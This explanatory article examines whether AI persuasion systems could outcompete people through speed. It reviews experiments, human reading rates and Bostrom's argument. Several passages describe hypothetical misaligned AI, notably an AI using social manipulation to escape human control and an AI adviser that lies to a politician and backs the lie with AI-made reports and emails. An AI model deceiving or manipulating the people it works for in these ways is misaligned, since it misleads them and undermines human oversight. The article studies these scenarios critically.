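# Human cognitive limits and machine speed: could AI persuasion systems outcompete people?

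## What does it mean to say machines would win a contest of persuasion?

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems, mostly chatbots built on large language models, to change what people believe or do. Campaigns, charities and advertisers have long paid people to do this work, and machines can now do some of it. Machines write faster than people, run in many copies at once, and can adjust their approach based on results. Some writers conclude that people will lose any long contest with them, whether as rival persuaders or as the audience.

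Suppose a campaigner knocks on an undecided voter's door two weeks before an election, and the next day the voter spends ten minutes chatting with an AI system used by the other candidate's campaign. The campaigner has had perhaps thirty conversations that day and remembers the handful that went well. The system is holding thousands at once, and if an argument about hospital waiting times changed minds in another town that morning, it can open with that argument in the afternoon. Most people would expect the system to win, but this example leaves out how anyone knows the argument changed minds, whether it will also work on this voter, and why she agreed to chat with the system at all.

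### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

The campaigner and the system are both persuaders, and the voter is their target. Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses the word this way. It builds on *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed et al., 2024), which treats persuasion as an umbrella term for rational persuasion, manipulation and mixtures of the two.

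Rational persuasion gives the target relevant facts and sound reasons, and it works only if the evidence survives her scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens her reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, which deliberately plants a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. Coercion removes her options without impairing her judgement. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) defines it as narrowing the target's acceptable choices to one, which she then rationally takes. A campaigner who explains a tax plan to a voter is persuading her rationally. If he invents a scandal about the rival candidate, he is manipulating her, and if he tells her that her employer will sack anyone who votes the wrong way, he is coercing her.

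Reasoning and manipulation are hard to tell apart in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) lists ten everyday tactics that people call manipulative, including guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure. Philosophers have tried to define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery or as pressure, but they have not agreed on a definition. The popular idea that manipulation is hidden influence doesn't cover nagging, which is hard to miss. Even accurate information can be a concern, because the persuader chooses which facts to present.

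Some writers use "persuasion" more narrowly. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves it for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and excludes manipulation. This usage is reasonable, but the broad one fits the experiments better, because a ten-point shift on a questionnaire looks the same whatever produced it. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" even though they set out to study manipulation. A finding that an AI system is persuasive therefore doesn't show whether it reasoned with people or tricked them.

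### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

Suppose 1,000 voters rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to two groups of 500. One group discusses the policy with a persuader, while the other chats about an unrelated topic, such as cooking. Afterwards everyone rates the policy again.

| Group | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Talked with the persuader | 48 | 58 |
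| Chatted about cooking | 48 | 50 |

The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups afterwards, 58 − 50 = 8 percentage points (pp). The 10-point rise within the persuader's group overstates the effect, because the people who talked about cooking also rose by 2 points without any persuasion, perhaps because they thought harder about the question the second time or saw something in the news. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the conversation, including traits nobody measured, so the researchers can attribute the 8-point difference to the persuader.

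A different sample of 1,000 voters would have given a slightly different estimate. The 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true effect. Suppose the ratings have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 25 points. The margin of error is then 1.96 × 25 × √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 3.1, and the interval runs from 4.9 to 11.1 pp. Adjusting for the first rating reduces this uncertainty because people's second ratings mostly resemble their first. If the correlation between the two is 0.8, the adjustment shrinks the unexplained spread to 25 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 15 points, and the interval narrows to 6.1 to 9.9 pp.

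The main experiments measure persuasion against a control group. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) defines the persuasive effect as the difference in average post-conversation opinion between people whom a chatbot tried to persuade and a control group. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measures opinion before and after the conversation as the average of three 0–100 ratings, and its control group chats with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic.

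An effect of 8 percentage points is the average shift in opinion, not the share of people who changed sides. Everyone might have moved by 8 points, or one person in ten by 80 and the rest not at all. Simon compares a shift of about ten points to entering a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

The comparison group matters just as much. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read information cards that favoured one side. The results therefore measure how much a conversation with a model adds to one-sided reading. This is a stiffer test than using a chat about cooking as the control, so the two kinds of result can't be compared directly.

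### Learning from every conversation

A persuader who can measure the effects of messages can use the results to improve them. Iterated optimisation is a repeated cycle of producing messages, measuring their effect, and keeping or changing them according to the result. The measurement, called the feedback signal, might be a click, a donation or a change between two attitude ratings. The cycle improves whatever is measured, so a campaign that tunes its messages on clicks will end up with messages people click on, which may or may not win votes.

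Human campaigners do this too, but with very little data. Suppose one opening line is 1 pp better than another, and keep the unexplained spread of 15 points from the example above. By the standard formula, a fair test requires about 3,500 conversations for each version, or 7,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A campaigner who manages 30 conversations a day would need nearly eight months, too long to use the result in the election. A system that holds 10,000 a day would finish within a day. Both estimates rest on the large assumption that every voter gives honest ratings before and after the conversation, which paid volunteers do but voters canvassed at home don't.

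Hackenburg and colleagues built a working example in the 2025 study. They used 56,283 conversations between people and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how far a given reply will shift the listener's belief. At every turn, the system drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. These predictions let the system compare drafts during a conversation without asking people to rate them. But the researchers still had to collect ratings from real people in batches and train on them. The system in the opening case revises itself after every conversation, which is much faster but harder to support with good measurements.

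### Three contests that share a name

People who talk about machines "winning" usually conflate three contests with different opponents. Hackenburg and colleagues use "contest" to describe both campaigns competing for an audience and people trying to oversee AI systems whose goals differ from their own.

In the contest against human persuaders, an AI system and a human campaigner try to persuade the same audience, and whoever shifts it further wins. In the 2026 experiments, which tested this kind of contest, AI systems beat champion debaters and professional canvassers in text conversations. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reported the result in his newsletter under the headline "AI can decisively out-persuade humans" (Clark (2026), *Import AI 462*). The headline refers only to the contest against human persuaders.

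In the contest against the target's resistance, the persuader has to overcome a voter's loyalties, habits, and suspicion of strangers who want something. Suppose her support for a candidate starts at 30 on a 0–100 scale, and she would vote for him at anything above 50. A human campaigner would raise her support to 37, and the AI system would raise it to 42. The system clearly outperforms the campaigner, but she still votes for the other candidate. Conversely, a mediocre system might win over someone whom no human persuader ever approached.

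The contest against society's defences includes every obstacle between a persuader and a population. Platforms verify accounts, electoral law restricts campaigns, journalists expose them, and rival campaigns answer back, increasingly with AI of their own. A system could persuade everyone it reaches and still reach hardly anyone. If both candidates bought the same system, machines would displace human campaigners, but neither candidate would be better off. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that influence might then pass to the companies that build and control the systems, since they could decide which positions their models argue for.

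Beating human persuaders is evidence of skill, which matters in all three contests. But it does not settle the other two, because doing better than another persuader does not show how far targets will finally move or how many of them a persuader can reach.

### Where the argument comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), though he stated its parts in separate chapters. One part is speed, and the forum entry *speed superintelligence* briefly defines a speed superintelligence as one that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, gives Bostrom's reasons for expecting one. Digital components run about ten million times faster than neurons, and people can easily edit and copy digital minds. He had made the same case in an earlier text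 for the website Edge, where he put the speed advantage at a million times and added that each new copy would start with all the knowledge its predecessors had accumulated.

The other part is social manipulation, one of six "superpowers" that Bostrom thought an AI system might use to take control of the world. It would use this one to escape human control, win support and steer people towards the actions it wanted. Bostrom warned that such a system might need only a few bits of communication to make people do what it wants, a line that *Book review: Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies by Nick Bostrom* (2026) quotes with approval. But *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, says that an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Experiments in which a chatbot beats a debater by a few points test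 for a far smaller advantage.

Bostrom's route from speed to persuasion also differs from the one in the opening case. His AI system is good at AI research and uses that skill to build its own social skills, so it does not have to learn them from millions of voters. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the reading group quotes, objected to the broader assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compared a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse, and Davis asked whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison.

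*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 forum post, presents the persuasive AI system as a trusted adviser rather than a salesman. In its central case, a politician's AI adviser has repeatedly been right, and one day it tells him falsely that a longtime human adviser is undermining him. A think-tank report and a flood of constituents' emails agree, but AI systems helped produce those too. He believes the lie because trusting the system has always served him well. The post claims that such a system could talk people into things somewhat outside what they currently find acceptable, but not that it could convince them that 1 + 1 = 3. The system's success in this story depends mostly on trust and on control over what the politician sees, and rather little on speed. A slow system with the same record and access might manage nearly as well.

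### The argument in five premises

The version that rests on speed and adaptability needs all of the following:

1. Machines produce and process language much faster than people do, and can run in many copies.
2. This speed gives a persuader better attempts, or more of them.
3. The persuader can score its attempts quickly and accurately enough to learn from them.
4. People, and the institutions that protect them, do not adapt at the same pace.
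5. No ceiling stops the gains before they become overwhelming.

From these it would follow that in any prolonged contest the machine ends up with a decisive advantage.

Hardly anyone disputes that machines are faster. The problem is the word "better" in the second premise, since a persuader can use speed to put more into one conversation, hold more conversations, or try more drafts before sending one, and there is no reason why these should improve persuasion equally.

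The premise about ceilings is the one people most often leave unstated, but the argument depends on it. Suppose the first revision of a message adds 2 percentage points to its effect and each later revision adds half as much as the one before. The total gain is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + …, which never exceeds 4 points. A system that revises daily gets within 0.1 points of that limit in six days. A human team that revises monthly gets there in six months, and from then on the two are practically level, so the system's speed gives it only a temporary lead.

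That conclusion assumes that the audience doesn't change. If voters tire of each approach after a few weeks, the monthly team keeps refining a message that no longer works, while the daily system keeps up. The machine's lead over human campaigners may therefore last longest when people adapt too fast for the campaigners to follow but slowly enough for the machine to. If people adapt too fast for the machine as well, it has no lasting influence on them either.

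For this argument, an advantage is decisive if human skill, training, resistance and defences could not offset it in real contests. Statistical significance is not enough, because it shows only that an effect is probably not zero. Changing an outcome is not enough either. A 1-percentage-point advantage may well decide an election that turns on half a point, but so may other small factors such as the weather, and the losing side can hire more canvassers next time. To show a decisive advantage, researchers would have to find that the machine's lead survives the best efforts of trained opponents, appears among people who are not paid to listen, lasts until those people act, and persists after platforms, rivals and targets have had time to respond.

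Sceptics argue that influence does not grow nearly as fast as writing speed. Simon, for example, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the difficult part. Sceptics also argue that the gains stop before old loyalties, rival messages and public defences cease to matter.

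## How large is the speed gap, and which part of it bears on persuasion?

In Bostrom's comparison, computer chips are about ten million times faster than neurons. If that ratio carried over to conversation, a chatbot could make ten million arguments in the time a canvasser needs for one, but no voter could read them all. A useful comparison for persuasion therefore has to include how fast people take in arguments.

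### The estimate of ten bits per second

The best-known figure for the speed of human behaviour is about 10 bits per second. It comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* by the Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024), who compiled measurements from most of a century. The senses gather about a billion bits per second, so only about one bit in a hundred million guides what a person does.

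A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty such answers can pick out one item from about a million, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Zheng and Meister's main example is a typist copying out a handwritten page, and the calculation has four steps:

1. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second.
2. At 5 characters per word, that makes 10 keystrokes a second.
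3. Each keystroke carries about 1 bit. If 32 keys were all equally likely, each would carry 5 bits, since 2⁵ = 32. But English is very predictable, and anyone who has read "hospital waiting ti" can supply the rest of the word. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put the true figure at roughly 1 bit per character.
4. The typist's rate is therefore 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second.

Meister gives a more intuitive version in The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*. In the next second, the typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters, which is about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Typists do depend on the predictability of English, because they slow down sharply when copying random characters.

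Zheng and Meister argue that slow fingers don't explain the low rate, using the example of blindfold speedcubing, in which a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. One record-holder looked at the cube for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second, and the speed of his hands had little effect on that rate. Memory contests give similar results. One champion memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, which is about 5 bits per second, and another learned the order of a pack of cards in under 13 seconds, which is about 18 bits per second.

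The figure of a billion bits per second comes from the eye. A single cone cell, one of the eye's light detectors, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and each eye has about 6 million of them, for a total of about 1.6 billion bits per second. That is the most the cells could send, whereas the 10 bits per second are what a person actually uses. The optic nerve carries at most 100 million bits per second, so the eye discards much of this information before it reaches the brain.

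The figure of 10 is also rounded. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* gives the measured range as about 5 to 20 bits per second, and Zheng and Meister's own list includes 39 for speech. Estimates for speech depend heavily on the method. At 160 words a minute, a comfortable pace for a talk, the typist's formula gives 13 bits per second. The figure of 39 comes from a comparison of 17 languages that left in much of the redundancy that Shannon's figure removes.

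### Objections to the estimate

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He and a colleague, Pruszynski, later made this case in a published comment. As Xie and Alanwar (2026) summarise it in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, controlling movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information.

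Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, calculated that describing the body's posture takes about 465 bits per second (14 × log₂(10) × 10), assuming 14 groups of joints, only ten possible positions for each, and ten recordings a second. Zheng and Meister would exclude most of this because they count only differences that matter to a task, and the exact angle of a typist's elbow doesn't change the text. The disagreement is therefore largely about what to measure. Sauerbrei accepts the low figure for conscious tasks and memories, and calls the argument for it "pretty airtight". Reading a campaign message and deciding what to think of it is mostly a conscious task, so his objection makes little difference to persuasion.

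Unconscious learning is harder to dismiss, because a tone of voice or a familiar image might influence a voter who never notices it. According to Neith's Caltech magazine article, *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, Meister thinks fast unconscious learning is possible in principle but knows of no proven case. His paper with Zheng discusses kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted to lines that ran within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, and learning this perfectly takes only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits.

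This reply is adequate for Zheng and Meister's purposes, but it gives little reason to think voters are hard to sway. A choice between two candidates is a single bit, so someone can learn very little, measured in bits, and still vote differently because of it.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, raises a different doubt while discussing devices that connect brains to computers. All the measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies and tools, so people may have a faster inner stream of plans or meanings that these measurements miss. Nobody has established how fast such a stream would be. Jiang also notes that a short sentence can convey a great deal when speaker and listener share a history. "Remember last winter" could mean a lot to a voter whose father spent a night on a hospital trolley, and nothing to her neighbour. A message's speed in bits per second therefore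 doesn't measure how strongly it affects the listener.

### How fast people read, speak and type

Researchers measure persuasive messages in words, so words per minute is the more convenient unit. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with a total of 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. Most adults read it at between 175 and 300. They read fiction slightly faster, at an average of 260, because its words are shorter.

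Psychologists had long quoted 300 words a minute as the normal reading rate, partly because of tests in which students read short or easy passages. The lower average of 238 comes to about 20 bits per second by the typist's formula, which is closer to Zheng and Meister's overall estimate than the 28 to 45 they derive for reading from eye movements.

People can read faster if they accept understanding less. Brysbaert cites a review of speed reading which concluded that nobody can exceed 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of comprehension. Education Progress' *Does reading speed matter?* puts the highest confirmed rate at 800. Readers reached that rate in a laboratory where, unlike in a chat window, words appeared one after another on the same spot, so their eyes never had to move.

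Speech is slower than silent reading. Audiobook narrators speak at 140 to 180 words a minute, and adults reading aloud average 183. *A Lingering Question Addressed* reports that listeners still understand speech well at up to 275 words a minute. One researcher cited by Brysbaert recommends 170 words a minute for dense radio news and 190 for lighter items, so a persuader who packs in facts may have to slow down for the audience to keep up.

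Typing is even slower. The New York Times reports that 168,000 volunteers averaged 51 words a minute, and only a small fraction reached 120. People composing an argument also need time to decide what to say.

People are also limited by working memory, the small amount of material they can keep in mind at once. Xie and Alanwar give the classic figure of about seven chunks. A chunk is anything the person already knows as a unit, which is why chess masters can remember a whole position as a few familiar patterns while a beginner has to remember each piece. A health economist might reduce a paragraph of hospital statistics to two points, while most voters would lose track by the fourth number. Readers can reread, but listeners have to condense speech as it arrives because their memory of the sounds fades almost at once.

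### How fast machines write

In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and arrived less than a second after the target's message. If the whole reply was ready by then, the systems were writing more than 17,000 words a minute. That is roughly 500 times as fast as the expert debaters they were competing with, but far short of ten million times as fast.

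Machines can also read quickly. The context windows of leading language models, meaning the amount of text they can take into account at once, now hold several books. A chat of a few thousand words uses little of that space, so the extra room helps mainly with preparation, for instance when the system has a file on the voter or a stack of policy papers to draw on. A human campaigner would need seven hours to read a 100,000-word briefing at 238 words a minute.

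Copies of a model can hold many conversations at once, but a person can't. Zheng and Meister point out that a guest at a noisy party hears all the conversations around her but can follow only one. In the first of the 2026 experiments, 56 debaters held 1,030 conversations, about 18 each.

Holding many conversations in parallel lets a campaign reach more people, but it doesn't make any single conversation faster. If a campaign runs a thousand copies of a chatbot to talk to a thousand voters, each voter still reads at her own pace. A thousand volunteers could hold just as many conversations, at much greater expense and with more variation in quality. The chatbot's advantage in reach and cost may be the larger one in an election, but it isn't a reason to expect one chatbot to beat one canvasser in front of the same voter.

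### Four speeds in one round of persuasion

A round of persuasion involves four speeds: how fast the persuader composes a message, how fast the target takes it in, how soon the persuader sees a result, and how fast the persuader learns from that result. Suppose the AI system from the opening example sends the undecided voter 294 words about hospital waiting times.

The system composes the message in less than a second. The voter needs about 74 seconds to read it at average speed, and she would need just as long if a person had written it.

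How long the persuader waits for a result depends on which result it cares about. The voter may answer within a minute. A rating of her attitude after the conversation takes longer, since conversations in the first of the 2026 experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes. Her vote is two weeks away. Hackenburg and colleagues had to contact people again five to ten months later to find out whether changes in attitude had lasted.

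Machines learn from existing results faster than people do. Software can compare thousands of conversations in less time than a campaign manager needs to read a few dozen. But when the target is a person, new results arrive only as fast as people respond.

Faster writing therefore barely shortens a round that ends with a vote. If a debater spends 95 seconds on a message and then waits two weeks for polling day, writing instantly would save less than a hundredth of one per cent of the total time. Running more copies of an AI system doesn't shorten the wait either, since a thousand copies talking to a thousand voters would collect a thousand results, but still only on polling day.

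### Why the gap shrinks to about seven

Within a conversation, the reader's pace limits how fast the exchange can go. The elite debaters averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per reply, or about 34 words a minute. An average typist could have typed each reply in 64 seconds, so the debaters probably spent the rest of the time reading the last message and thinking.

A machine that wrote instantly could still deliver text only as fast as the target reads. An average reader takes in about 238 words a minute, so the machine could deliver about seven times as much as the debater, who produces 34. The ratio would be about five for a slow reader, at 175 words a minute, and nearly nine for a fast one, at 300. Even at the laboratory record of 800, it would be only about 23.

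The result depends more heavily on the human persuader:

| Human persuader | Words per minute | Most that an instant writer could deliver to an average reader, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Elite debater typing replies | 34 | 7.0 |
| Average typist | 51 | 4.7 |
| Advanced typist | 120 | 2.0 |
| Speaker giving a talk | 160 | 1.5 |

The experiments allow a rough check. In a later round, after coaching, the debaters wrote about 59 words per message over 4.7 turns, or about 280 words per conversation. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message over 6.5 turns, or about 1,900. The ratio is again about seven, although the close match is partly luck, because the targets also spent time typing and some conversations ran longer than others. An average reader needs eight minutes to read 1,900 words. That leaves little room for more text in a conversation of about 15 minutes, and if a system wrote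 twice as much, its targets would probably skim.

Much of the gap in the table also seems to come from making people type. A canvasser might speak at 160 words a minute, and a voter reading a chatbot's messages takes in only about 50% more. If the chatbot talks instead, it can reach about 275 words a minute, 1.7 times the canvasser's pace, before comprehension starts to fall quickly, though most people would find it strange to be spoken to that fast. Any advantage from delivering more words should therefore be much smaller in speech than in text. The 2026 experiments used only text, where the human persuaders were at their slowest.

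A fast system can still use its spare speed to draft many replies and send only the best, because the voter's reading speed doesn't limit the number of drafts. While she spends 74 seconds reading one reply, a system that writes 17,000 words a minute could draft about 21,000 words of possible answers to whatever she says next, then send the best 300. The system that Hackenburg and colleagues built in 2025 did this on a small scale, drafting at least twelve replies at every turn. But extra drafts help only if the system can tell which will persuade her, and writing speed doesn't give it that ability.

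### Contests without a human reader

Speed gives machines a much larger advantage in chess and electronic trading. Zheng and Meister note that even grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. A chess program can examine millions of positions before it moves, and the rules determine at once whether the game is won. It can also play against itself all night and learn from every game. In electronic trading, programs trade with each other, and the order that arrives a fraction of a second earlier can get the better price without anyone having to read or believe it. In both fields, composing a move or order, taking it in, waiting for the result and learning from it can all happen at machine speed.

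Speed can matter so much in games that organisers limit it. In tournaments of StarCraft, a fast-moving strategy game, programs may play against people only if they act no faster than a human player could sustain. A voter's reading speed similarly limits an AI system that tries to persuade her through text.

Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents began talking in English. Once each had confirmed that the other was also an AI, they switched to modem-like sounds that no human listener could follow, since they no longer needed to communicate at a human pace. An AI persuader can't make that switch when its target is a human, such as a voter. It could if the person had left a decision, such as the choice of an electricity supplier, to an AI assistant. The person's reading speed would then no longer protect them.

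## Do AI systems out-persuade skilled people, and is speed the reason?

In a text conversation, an AI system can send about seven times as many words as an expert debater can type. This matters only if the extra words persuade people. The best evidence comes from 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, who tested AI systems against skilled human persuaders, then slowed the systems to a human pace to see how much of their lead remained.

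Earlier comparisons had mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that compared messages by language models with messages by people. Neither side was clearly ahead: the average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, that average is half a point. But about three quarters of the variation between the studies reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average may hide clear wins for either side. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes a small study in which 33 people role-played making a decision, such as whether to go vegan, and found GPT-4 more persuasive than human persuaders on every topic. GPT-4 made more arguments and wrote more, though the human persuaders were better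 at asking questions. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, criticised much of this early research for giving the human persuaders little reason to try hard.

### Five kinds of human opponent

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 targets. In the first three, each target rated one of ten positions on British policy. Software then randomly assigned targets to an AI persuader, a human persuader who was online at that moment, or the control group. Nobody told targets whether their partner was human. The two sides took strict turns, and targets could leave after the second turn.

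The AI persuaders were models from four companies, including GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In these three experiments they all had the same instruction, to persuade by providing information, because the team's 2025 study had found that this worked best for changing attitudes. Their opponents came from five groups:

| Human persuaders | Background and preparation | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|
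| Random laypeople | 132 people recruited online | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 world-championship debaters, with about five practice conversations each | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after using a coaching tool | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 canvassers from a British firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 |

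The experts could choose their issues, research them in advance and compete for bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and had a week to prepare. They were much stronger opponents than volunteers with nothing at stake, although none of them was a politician, a negotiator or a friend of the person they were trying to persuade.

### How large the lead was

The AI systems beat every group. The canvassers moved their targets by 6.9 points relative to the control group, and the AI systems moved theirs by almost twice as much. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that such results do not carry over to the real world, but accepts that AI systems are superhuman persuaders "on paper".

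Accounts of the experiments give the AI systems' lead over the elite debaters as either 4.6 or 6.0 points, and both figures are correct. The researchers got 4.6 by fitting one statistical model to the first three experiments together, which compares the debaters with the AI systems' average across all three. This figure is better for comparing debaters with canvassers or laypeople. They got 6.0 by comparing the debaters only with the AI systems in the first experiment, where the debaters competed, so this figure is better for judging how they did against the opponents they faced.

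The choice also affects how useful coaching looks. The 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters comes from a comparison within the second experiment, so the right starting point is 6.0. On that basis, the gap shrank by 1.9 points, or almost a third. Starting from 4.6 would put the reduction at only 0.5 points, making it seem that coaching did almost nothing.

The coaching tool let debaters chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the target, and check what the AI would have said at any point. They had never received feedback on how persuasive they were. Some of the improvement may still reflect who came back, since 13 of the 56 debaters did not, and the keenest may have been more likely to return. The debaters did not learn to write faster. Their messages grew by only five words, and they spent 15 seconds longer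 on each.

Finding more talented people would not obviously help either. After allowing for chance, the researchers estimated that the standard deviation among persuaders within a group was typically only about 0.7 points. Someone two standard deviations better than her group's average would therefore gain 1.4 points, well short of what she would need, and no individual persuader outperformed the AI systems. The estimate is least certain for the elite debaters, because their results were so similar that the model found no variation among them and the researchers used the figure for all the groups combined instead.

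Dropouts don't explain the AI systems' lead. Between 4% and 5% of targets in the first three experiments left before giving a final rating, and in the first two, more left conversations with humans than with AI systems. But the AI systems stayed ahead under worst-case assumptions about who had dropped out. Tiredness doesn't explain the lead either, because the human persuaders were as effective in their later conversations as in their earlier ones.

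### What happened when the machine slowed down

In the second experiment, some targets exchanged messages with an AI system that had to match the debaters' message length and pace from the first experiment. The researchers aimed for messages of 51 words that arrived after an average of 92 seconds. The delay was easy to impose because the software could hold each message back for a time drawn at random around that average.

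Length was harder, since models obey word limits only loosely. The researchers therefore gave each model a new word limit every day:

ℓ = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the target average, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already finished. Suppose a model has finished a quarter of its conversations and has averaged 63 words instead of 51. Its next limit is (51 − 0.25 × 63) / 0.75 = 47 words, which would bring the overall average back to 51. The models ended up averaging 55 words, close enough to the debaters' average for a fair comparison.

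When both sides had to send short messages slowly, some of the most capable AI models were no more persuasive than coached debaters. The difference was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6, which rules out a lead close to the original 4.1 points. The slowed systems did 4.2 points worse than the unconstrained ones.

This is the strongest evidence that speed gives machines their advantage, because the researchers changed the pace deliberately instead of comparing fast talkers with slow ones. But speed doesn't explain every lead in the table equally well. If the AI loses 4.2 points when slowed, it should still beat the uncoached debaters by about 6.0 − 4.2 = 1.8 points and random laypeople by about 8.2 − 4.2 = 4.0. These estimates are rough because they combine results from different experiments and statistical models. Laypeople may also have written less than the debaters,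 in which case pace would explain more of their deficit. Still, the natural reading is that speed explains why AI beats the best-prepared people, while ordinary people also lose for other reasons.

### From more words to more claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the words matter because of the facts they contain, and that the density of claims explains the AI's lead. An unconstrained AI system made about 37 fact-checkable claims in a conversation, while a slowed one made about 12. A debater arguing about hospital waiting times might have room for one statistic and one comparison with another country, while the AI can add the cost per patient, the results of a pilot scheme and the number of unfilled nursing posts.

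The researchers checked this using targets' ratings of their partners. Slowing the AI lowered ratings by about 11.8 points on a 100-point scale both for the strength of its arguments and for how much targets felt they had learned. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7 points, and targets found the slowed AI more human. So slowing the AI affected information more than rapport.

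They also found that the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect (R² = 0.89) across 13 experimental conditions, some with human persuaders and some with AI. The fit was equally close among the humans alone. When the researchers put the number of claims and the number of words into the same model, claims were the better predictor, so a long message without facts would probably persuade less than one with them.

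The relationship is logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of claims adds about the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings. If claims explain the whole 4.2-point difference, each doubling adds about 2.6 points. To gain another 4.2 points, the AI would need to make about 114 claims. At its usual rate of one claim per 51 words, that would take almost 5,900 words, or 25 minutes of reading at average speed. Few voters would read that much. The writing speed that produced the AI's present lead therefore can't extend it very far unless the AI also makes its points in fewer words.

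Nobody knows why more claims persuade more. Each claim may persuade a little. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular voter, such as the nursing shortage for someone whose sister is a nurse. Or people may not weigh the claims at all, and take their number as a sign that the case is strong. If the second explanation is true, a persuader who could guess the right argument for each voter would need only one claim, rather than the dozens still needed under the other two.

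### Doubts about the explanation

The slowed AI sent shorter messages and sent them later, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of delay. That would require one version that sends 294 words after 92 seconds and another that sends 55 words at once, and the researchers tested neither. A target who waits a minute and a half for each reply may get bored, look at her phone, or think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the last possibility, suggesting that long, rapid messages may leave people less chance to argue back in their heads. If so, speed would work partly by limiting how much people think, which is more troubling than the explanation about facts.

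Other evidence does suggest that facts help make chatbots persuasive. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that, in experiments during the American, Canadian and Polish election campaigns, chatbots were far less persuasive when researchers told them not to use facts. That instruction doesn't slow a chatbot down, so speed alone can't explain the result.

The close fit between claims and persuasion is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on 13 averages, and averaging over hundreds of conversations hides nearly all the differences between individuals. The researchers also analysed single conversations and found that humans and AI systems were about equally persuasive at the same number of claims. The estimated difference was 0.9 points in the AI's favour, with an interval from 3.0 in its favour to 1.1 in the humans' favour. But a debater who writes 280 words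 in a conversation can hardly fit in 37 claims, so humans and unconstrained AIs can rarely have made the same number, and the statistical model has to extrapolate to compare them.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Suppose a retired nurse finds a chat about hospital funding interesting and stays for ten turns, while a bored student leaves after two. The nurse will hear more claims, but she may also have been readier to change her mind from the start. If so, researchers would mistake the effect of her interest for the effect of the claims.

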